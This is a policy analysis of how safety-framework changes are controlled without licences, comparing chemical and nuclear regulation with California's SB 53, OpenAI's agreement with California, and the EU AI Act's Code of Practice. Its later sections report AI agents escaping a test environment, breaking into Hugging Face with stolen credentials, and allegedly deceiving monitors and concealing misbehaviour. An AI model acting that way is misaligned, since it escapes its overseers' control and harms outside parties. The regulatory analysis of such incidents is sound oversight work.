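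The operator of an upper-tier site must write a safety report. Under the British requirements, set out in *Purposes of safety reports*, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. A public authority then examines the report. In England, according to *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, that authority is the Environment Agency, acting jointly with either the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or the nuclear regulator.

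The EU had to get these reports from companies that were already running their sites, and an AI regulator would face the same problem. The EU gave existing upper-tier sites until June 1, 2016 to submit their reports and let national authorities shut down any site that missed the deadline, which gave regulators leverage over businesses that were already operating.

An operator could still meet the deadline with a vague report. Irish inspectors assess reports against published criteria, and the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) describes what they do when a report falls short. They can ask for more information, or reject a seriously deficient report and require a new one. Under the directive, the authority must prohibit the use of all or part of a site if the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient", though the operator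 can appeal. The operator must also be able to prove at any time that it has taken all the necessary measures, so the authority doesn't need to wait for an accident before acting.

In Britain, the safety report requirement is close to a license for new sites. The operator can't start building or operating an upper-tier site until it has received the authority's conclusions on its safety report. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* treats safety reports as part of "permissioning", in which an activity can start or continue only with HSE's consent, a license or HSE's acceptance of a safety case. But HSE lists licenses separately, and the authority has to issue a prohibition if it wants to stop a new site from opening. Existing sites can keep operating while the authority reads their reports.

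COMAH isn't a pure example of regulation without licenses, because many sites need other permissions too. HSE's *Understanding COMAH* describes inspections under separate environmental permitting rules, which apply to some COMAH sites. Installations covered by those rules cannot legally run without a permit. In Britain, companies also need consent from a planning authority to store large amounts of hazardous substances. However, these permits and consents mainly concern pollution and land use, and the regulator examines the safety report separately and has a separate power to prohibit operation.

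### How Seveso sites make changes

Operators have to review their safety reports before any modification that could have "significant consequences" for major-accident hazards. They must update the report where necessary and give the authority the details before making the change. They must also tell the authority about significant increases or decreases in the quantity of a dangerous substance, and about plans to close the site.

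For most changes, the operator must give advance notice but doesn't need prior approval. The authority can object or prohibit the use of the modified plant, but if it does nothing, the operator can usually go ahead. Britain is stricter with sites that count as new, broadly those that have opened, or entered the upper tier because of a modification, since June 2015. These sites can't make modifications that change their inventory of dangerous substances until they have received the authority's conclusions on the safety report.

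The weak point is the word "significant", which a consultancy calls subjective in guidance published by the Chemical Industries Association. The consultancy suggests that operators start with their risk assessment and treat a change as significant if it increases the risk. That is stricter than the NRC's test, which allows minimal increases. HSA's *Guidance on Significant Modifications* also helps operators decide which changes to submit and what information to send. Both documents are attempts to turn a vague word into a usable test, as NEI did for "minimal" with its numerical limits.

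The authority checks the operator's decisions through inspections. The directive calls for a site visit at least once a year for upper-tier sites and every three years for lower-tier sites, unless the authority has based its program on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Inspectors have to check that the safety report matches conditions on site, which it did not at Millstone. The British authority tries to limit the time it spends assessing reports in the office so that it has more time on site. After an important violation, inspectors must return within six months.

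An earlier version of COMAH did not prevent the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. In 2004, a contractor had replaced the switch meant to stop fuel from flowing into a storage tank when the tank was too full. The new switch did the same job as the old one but needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody fitted one. When the tank's ordinary gauge stuck, the switch failed to respond and the tank overflowed. The explosion injured more than 40 people. The new switch looked like a replacement in kind, so even a site with a strong approval system might not have reviewed it.

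Differences in the plants, the reporting requirements and the regulators' budgets make it difficult to tell whether the European rules prevent more accidents than OSHA's. But unlike OSHA's rule, Seveso requires someone outside the company to look at the baseline of every upper-tier site.

### What can replace the license?

| Function | Energy Department facilities | US chemical plants | Seveso and COMAH sites |
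|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | Yes | No | Authority examines upper-tier safety reports |
| Sorting test | Unreviewed safety question | Replacement in kind, for internal review only | "Significant consequences" for major-accident hazards |
| Prior approval | Yes | No | Mostly advance notice |
| Inspection power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping power | Yes | Generally through a court | Yes |

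Change control can exist without a license, so the collapse claim is too strong if it means otherwise. The Energy Department runs a complete version of change control, and under Seveso most of the same functions apply to private companies that the government neither owns nor pays. OSHA's rule comes closest to fitting the claim, because the employer writes the baseline and approves its own changes, but the employer must still meet a legal standard that it can't rewrite.

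All three regimes have a public authority with inspection power. They therefore provide no evidence that change control works when a company invites its own inspectors or has none, and little evidence that contracts, insurers or outside auditors could replace the authority. The Energy Department relies on contracts, but it also enforces a federal regulation.

Inspectors in these industries can also judge a plant by technical standards that the operator did not write. OSHA requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". These practices include protecting pressure vessels from overpressure, so an inspector at Geismar could have objected to the isolated reboiler without having approved the plant's design. In Britain, HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* contains criteria for judging whether a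 site meets an appropriate design standard. OSHA can probably manage without an approved baseline because inspectors can partly rely on engineering codes instead.

AI has no settled practice comparable to the chemical industry's. An inspector with full access to an AI developer could establish whether it had followed its framework, but would find it much harder to show that the framework was inadequate. If the developer then weakened the framework, the inspector would have little outside the framework to judge the change by. An approved baseline would therefore matter more for AI than for chemical plants.

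The Seveso Directive provides change control without an operating license by combining a deadline for the safety report with the power to prohibit use. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission somewhat similar powers over AI models on the market. But the British Seveso authority allows itself four months to examine a revised safety report, or six if the changes are more significant, and Anthropic has revised its safety policy much more often than that. An authority working at this speed could not examine every version before the next one replaced it, so it would need a test that limited its review to the few changes that weakened a commitment.

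## How much of the structure do SB 53 and California's agreement with OpenAI supply?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to have a safety framework and to follow it. But no authority has to approve the framework, and the developer can change it at any time, provided it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI also signed an agreement with California in October 2025 so that it could restructure. The agreement protects a committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, but OpenAI can still change the wording of its framework.

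### What SB 53 requires

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

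Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its own models inside the company.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject, but it doesn't require the approach to be good. It doesn't specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards should follow from it. A developer could probably satisfy the law by promising to add safeguards "as appropriate", and would take on more legal risk by promising something specific. This rewards the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

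The framework is still a better baseline than a voluntary document, because the attorney general can sue a company for departing from it. It resembles the baseline that a chemical company writes under OSHA's rule, except that OSHA's inspectors can also rely on engineering codes. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. That clause may become more useful as such standards develop.

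Parts of the baseline can also be secret, because a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### How a developer changes its framework

One of the ten subjects the developer must describe is how it updates the framework itself, "including any criteria that trigger updates" (§ 22757.12(a)(6)). These criteria don't need anyone's approval, whereas the sorting procedures of the Energy Department's contractors do. The criteria also cover when the company should revise its framework, not which revisions need someone else's consent.

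SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Materiality is the law's only test for sorting framework changes, and the law doesn't define it. Zhu's six criteria show that a definition is possible, but for now each developer decides for itself which changes are material, and it doesn't have to justify the others.

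SB 53 treats changes that weaken the document the same as any other changes, unlike the NRC's rule for emergency plans. For example, a developer has the same duties whether it halves its safety testing or doubles it.

SB 53 also seems to let a company act on a change to its framework before publishing the change. Suppose a framework requires a certain test before every release. On March 1 the company deletes the requirement, on March 2 it releases a model without running the test, and on March 31 it publishes the new framework with its reasons. A court might still decide that the previously published version bound the company on March 2.

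The main obstacle would be the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it releases a model. In it, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. An attentive reader might notice a missing test, but the model would already be out by then.

Small changes could also accumulate. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a change log or keep old versions of their frameworks, so anyone who wanted to compare the latest text with the original would need to have saved a copy.

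SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks but not to get prior approval, so a developer can weaken its framework over everyone's objections. There is still a reasonable case for requiring no more. Developers revise their frameworks often, and a duty to publish doesn't delay useful corrections. It also deals with much of Zhu's worry about silent revision, since a developer that hides a material change now breaks the law. The legislature was mainly aiming at openness, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes the law as focused largely on transparency and reporting.

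### How would the state find out?

SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to inspect AI developers. The state depends mostly on what developers and their employees choose to tell it, so the law tries to make them tell the truth.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company would probably violate this ban if it claimed to have dropped a test for being unreliable when it had really dropped the test because a model failed it. The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone doesn't excuse a careless claim. A company that gives an honest but very weak reason for a change, however, doesn't violate the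 ban.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This matters because companies run new models internally before the public can use them. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

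Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the full assessment or reject a poor one. The law requires it to review reports of serious incidents, but not these summaries. The office was also slow to set up its reporting system, which it had not yet released when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* was published.

Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, including by departing from its framework, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing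 evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

George Galatis's complaint about Millstone is a good argument for these rules. But he could point to a safety analysis that the NRC had reviewed, while an AI employee who told the attorney general about a weakened framework might be reporting something legal.

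### Penalties and court orders

Under section 22757.15, a large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties can't sue a developer for noncompliance with these duties.

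A sum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

SB 53's maximum fine is about six times OSHA's maximum for a willful violation, so it isn't unusually low for a safety law. But OSHA has inspectors who can walk through a plant and cite dozens of separate violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer ignored a safeguard for 100 days, the attorney general might argue that it had committed 100 violations, while the developer would say it had committed one.

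The penalty section of SB 53 doesn't allow a court to order a developer to stop anything, although another part of the bill lets employees ask a court for an injunction against retaliation. An earlier bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would have let the attorney general seek an injunction against a developer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that Wiener also dropped the earlier bill's section on outside audits, though he predicted that audits might return under the next governor.

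California's Unfair Competition Law might give courts a way to enforce a developer's framework. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other statutes, and courts can issue injunctions under it. SB 53 states that its duties add to those in existing law and don't limit existing remedies. The attorney general could therefore argue that a developer that broke its framework had engaged in unfair competition, and ask a judge to order it to comply. This is probably the most direct way to get a court order based on SB 53, but even if it succeeded, the developer could still amend the framework.

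### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer.

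OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and relied on a clarification in the safety report it had published for GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model had High cybersecurity capabilities and could also work autonomously for long periods, and it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for that long. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

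Adding this second condition to OpenAI's framework would have been a material change under Zhu's criteria, because it would have altered what triggers a commitment and fewer models would have needed the safeguards. SB 53 would then have required OpenAI to publish the new text and justify it. By describing the condition as a clarification, OpenAI could reach the same result without modifying the framework.

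OpenAI could fairly reply that any framework contains sentences its authors didn't think through, and that somebody has to decide what they mean. OpenAI also explained its reading publicly in its safety report instead of waiting 30 days, and a developer that kept such a decision to itself would be behaving much worse.

Before 1999, nuclear operators and NRC staff also disagreed about what 50.59 meant, but the NRC could enforce its reading. When OpenAI interprets its framework, it has no prior agreement with an outside authority about what the text means.

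Reinterpreting a framework avoids the rules for modifying one, but a court could still reject OpenAI's reading. SB 53's good-faith exception applies to false statements, not to a developer's failure to follow its framework, so a sincere misreading would not automatically be a defense. The attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge that the original wording was clear enough for OpenAI to have violated it.

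Even a victory might not achieve much, because OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding the second condition to its framework just before the release and publishing a justification. The model would have had the same safeguards. A better test for sorting changes would be whether fewer models now need safeguards, regardless of whether the company calls the change an amendment or a clarification.

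### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

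This seems like an event a safety agency would want to hear about, but it reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and recognizes only four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
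| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Control lost, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

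The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not trying to provoke deception, so the exclusion may not apply. California has since alleged that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehavior and tried to deceive monitors. If the agents in this attack did so, and the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI may have had to report it. But the developer makes that judgment first, and if it wrongly decides not to report an incident, the state may never learn of it.

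OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, within the 15 days the law would have allowed, so the gap didn't keep it secret. The rules matter more for incidents that nobody else notices. The state claims that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A developer generally has no duty to tell the state when it loses control of a model and nobody gets hurt, even though such near misses could show that its safeguards are failing.

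After the attack, OpenAI knew that agents could escape an environment it had treated as isolated. Unlike the Energy Department's rule on errors in a safety analysis, SB 53 didn't require the company to stop using that environment or to reassess its safeguards for the state.

The law may still apply to the attack through OpenAI's framework, which has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. If OpenAI broke a commitment in the framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the attack itself wasn't reportable.

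In August, OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53. Little time remained, as the legislative session ended on August 31, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. It isn't clear that the request changed anything. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two AI laws about outside auditors that Newsom signed on September 9, and an order nine days later for experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws. In November, California was still making recommendations, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

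### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled people by claiming to test under strict control and constant oversight.

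Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to. He could not get either under SB 53's penalty section. If he had relied on SB 53 and proved a separate violation in each of 80 incidents, which would be difficult, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, or 0.2 percent of $40 billion in revenue.

The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower limit of $2,500 per violation, but courts can find a very large number of violations. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. A company that makes the same misleading safety claim to millions of customers might therefore face larger penalties under this older law than under SB 53.

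The case also shows that the state is far from having inspection power. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

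None of the state's allegations has been tested at trial, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the redactions. But an NRC inspector wouldn't have needed to sue to see the records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and that the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

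The lawsuit supports the functional claim because it shows that a state can seek a court order against an AI developer that has no license to lose. But it is a slow substitute for a regulator. Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and he must convince a judge that OpenAI created a public danger or deceived people. OpenAI, unlike Millstone's owner, can keep working while the case is pending, unless a judge orders otherwise.

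A suit about deception can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Bonta can use OpenAI's assurances against the company because they were fairly specific. A developer that promised less would be harder to sue, which is the same problem SB 53 has with vague frameworks.

### What the agreement with OpenAI protects

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. This gave him some influence when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made several commitments in return.

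The most important terms of California's agreement with OpenAI concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's board deals with safety, it may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

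The committee's power to block a model could limit the damage from a weakened framework. If OpenAI raised a threshold so that a dangerous model no longer crossed it, the model would pass under the revised framework, but the committee could still block it.

The committee may also be able to refuse a change to the safety framework under the agreement's approval right, since such a change is arguably an action relating to safety. OpenAI's published procedure leaves this unclear. But the approval would still come from another part of OpenAI. The agreement doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI doesn't have to tell the attorney general before rewriting it.

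The attorney general instead receives notice of changes to who makes the decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a change to the company's charter that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce its other special rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

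This is a much clearer test for sorting changes than "material modification", because whether a headquarters has moved is hard to dispute. The attorney general can demand information relevant to his review and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He must also receive advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't say how far in advance or give him the same rights when he receives that notice.

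The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of these changes, which may give him time to ask a court to intervene, but he can't veto them under the agreement. Seveso sites similarly give advance notice of significant changes, but a Seveso authority can itself prohibit a dangerous operation.

The agreement is harder for OpenAI to undo than its safety framework. OpenAI can rewrite the framework alone, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end the agreement. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring only on condition that the company had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he later found that it had misled him, he might be able to reopen the question, which would worry OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty.

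California's attorney general has limited means of finding out what OpenAI is doing. Senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. OpenAI has to provide timely information about its operations, but the agreement gives the state no right to enter its offices, search its records or interview its engineers.

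Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use the powers the agreement protects. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreement partly addresses this by keeping the committee's chair off the company's board. It also required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one other nonprofit director serve only on the nonprofit's board. The rest can serve on both boards, so most of the people meant to check the company may also be running it.

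The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing its models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded a safer testing environment, but only if it had known that the existing one was flawed. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

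The state doesn't appear to have based its investigation on the agreement. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention the restructuring. The lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, but its stated grounds would apply to any business in California.

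Bonta's position in 2025 was a little like the NRC's before it licenses a reactor, because OpenAI wanted something and he could make it difficult to get. He could have tried to review OpenAI's safety framework and require his consent before OpenAI could weaken it. He secured the committee's powers instead, perhaps because a charity supervisor is better qualified to judge a board than a test for dangerous capabilities. He had this leverage because OpenAI started as a charity, and the attorney general has no similar way to obtain such commitments from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which did not.

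## How much of the structure does the EU Code of Practice supply?

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law for AI developers, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. Companies that sign the Code must send every new version of their safety framework within days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act lets the Commission take a model off the European market, but a signatory can still weaken its framework without asking anyone outside the company.

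### The Act and the Code

The Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, companies must test models with systemic risk, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

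The duty to have a safety framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention safety frameworks. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

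A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code hasn't necessarily broken the law. The Commission could use the broken promise as evidence that the company is failing to meet Article 55, but the company could reply that it controls the risk by other means.

### Writing and updating a framework

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must write a "state-of-the-art" framework for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Among other things, the framework must contain:

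- the points at which the company will run extra tests on a model, and its reasons for choosing them;
- the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable, the safeguards each tier calls for, and an estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model;
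- how it updates the framework and determines that an update is final.

Measure 1.2 requires the company to carry out what the framework describes, including a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market.

SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach. The Code adds the words "state-of-the-art", which give the AI Office a reason to object to a framework that is vague or out of date. However, the Code defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to manage the risks. Chemical companies also help shape the engineering practices that OSHA relies on, but thousands of firms and engineers share those practices. If the few leading AI developers all dropped the same test, the AI Office might find it hard to argue that best practice still required it.

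Measure 1.3 requires the company to keep the framework up to date and to give every update a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. SB 53 requires a justification only for material modifications.

The company must also assess its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its compliance with it, has become materially weaker. The Code gives the example of a serious incident or near miss, involving the company's model or a similar one, that suggests a risk is no longer acceptable. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore have obliged several companies, not just OpenAI, to reassess their frameworks.

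In each assessment, the company first asks whether the framework is adequate for its current models and for those it expects to develop over the next 12 months. It then lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. If these departures could recur, it must make a plan to prevent them. The list would help catch a company that leaves its framework unchanged but stops following it, as Millstone's owner did with its safety analysis. But the company assesses itself, and the Code doesn't require it to send the result to the AI Office, which may have to ask for it.

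Under Measure 1.4, a company must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework and any update within five business days of the version being "confirmed". The public may see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Can a change take effect before the AI Office sees it?

A change can take effect before the AI Office sees it. The company has five days to share an update, starting when the update is "confirmed", which means it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

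Suppose the company in the SB 53 example deleted its test on a Monday and released the model on Tuesday. Under the Code, it would have until the following Monday to send the new framework to the AI Office, instead of the 30 days SB 53 allows for publishing it. This is an improvement, but both sets of rules allow the company to act before it discloses the change.

The timing is better for a company's first framework, which the company must confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office should therefore receive it about a week before release. The Code doesn't set a similar waiting period for updates.

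The company also sends the AI Office a separate Model Report for each model, which contains the test results and the company's detailed argument that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update this report if something materially undermines the argument, such as new abilities or a new way of using the model. For its most capable models, the company must usually send an updated report at least every six months.

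| What the company does | What it must finish first | When the AI Office gets the document |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its framework | Internal approval and a changelog | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Changes a model on the market in a way that undermines its safety argument | A full risk assessment and an updated Model Report | Within five business days of internal approval of the report |
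| Releases a new model | A full risk assessment and a Model Report | By the release date |

If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days to deliver a Model Report, but it must send an interim version with its main safety argument without delay.

Measure 7.6 is the closest the Code comes to a sorting test. In each Model Report, the company has to identify the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and it has to revisit the argument if one of them occurs. This is much like asking whether a new relief valve affects something the factory's safety calculation relied on. The measure also covers changes to the model itself, which a company could otherwise make without changing its framework.

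But if a change fails this test, the company assesses it again rather than submitting it to the AI Office for approval. The Code resembles OSHA's management-of-change rule in this respect.

### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company must sort its models into risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after testing, or someone finds a way around the safeguards.

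Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it has to fix the problem before going ahead. This may mean adding safeguards, keeping the model off the market or recalling it. Because the promise also covers development and internal use, a company that followed it strictly might have to stop training a model it never planned to release.

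The company still chooses the tiers. Under the Code, an AI developer performs the test, as a nuclear operator does, but also sets the limit and picks the method. If OpenAI rewrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity so that Astra no longer met it, OpenAI would have to justify the new wording and show it to the AI Office, but the Code would not require it to wait for a reply.

### What the Commission can do

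The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act on August 2, 2026. Its powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a company. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A company can be fined for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer. If the AI Office asked why a company had deleted a test from its framework, for instance, inventing a reason would be a serious legal risk.

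Article 92, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to the model's source code. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that employees have. It can also tell the company to turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

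Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission most of the powers of an inspector. It can run its own tests on a model, whereas OSHA's inspectors can look at a reboiler but can't operate the plant themselves. But the articles concern documents and models. They don't give officials a right to enter a company's offices and question its engineers, who may know about departures from the framework that no document records.

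Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and a company that refuses can face a fine. The procedural rules also let the Commission order urgent interim measures if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent violation of the Act. It can use these to keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings.

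Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. Christoph adds that the Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays caused by leaving enforcement of the EU's privacy law to national authorities.

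A developer can therefore enter the European market without a license but still be excluded from it later. Seveso III treats existing chemical plants in roughly the same way. Once the Commission restricts a model, the company loses European sales until the dispute ends, so delay starts to hurt the company, as it did at Millstone.

However, the Commission's order would apply only to the European market, whereas a reactor that the NRC shuts down can't run anywhere. In 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator objected, but kept offering it elsewhere. A company could likewise keep offering a restricted model outside Europe and using it internally in California.

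### Is a weaker framework enough for the Commission to act?

The Commission can question a company about weakening its framework straight away, because Article 91 doesn't require it to prove a violation first. It probably couldn't fine the company for the change alone. It would need to show that the company had violated the Act, most likely by failing to assess or reduce systemic risks as Article 55 requires.

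Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The clause granting this power doesn't mention Article 55. To demand new safeguards, the Commission has to evaluate the model under Article 92 and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it doesn't need to prove a violation.

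The power to restrict or recall a model has no separate condition, so the Commission could argue that it needs neither an evaluation nor a violation. A company would surely reply that a recall isn't "necessary and appropriate" when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. No court has settled this. The Commission does need an apparent violation for urgent interim measures.

The AI Office could ask the company that deleted a test on Monday why it did so, and then evaluate the released model. If the model proved dangerous, the Commission could require safeguards or a recall. The Commission would have little basis for acting if the model proved safe, even though the company had weakened its framework and might release a more dangerous model under it next month.

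A nuclear operator in this position would need approval simply because the change took the plant too far from its accepted safety analysis. The EU's powers mostly depend on whether a model is dangerous or a company has broken the law. The EU can therefore act against a dangerous model that complies with its developer's framework, but its powers are poorly suited to stopping a framework from gradually weakening.

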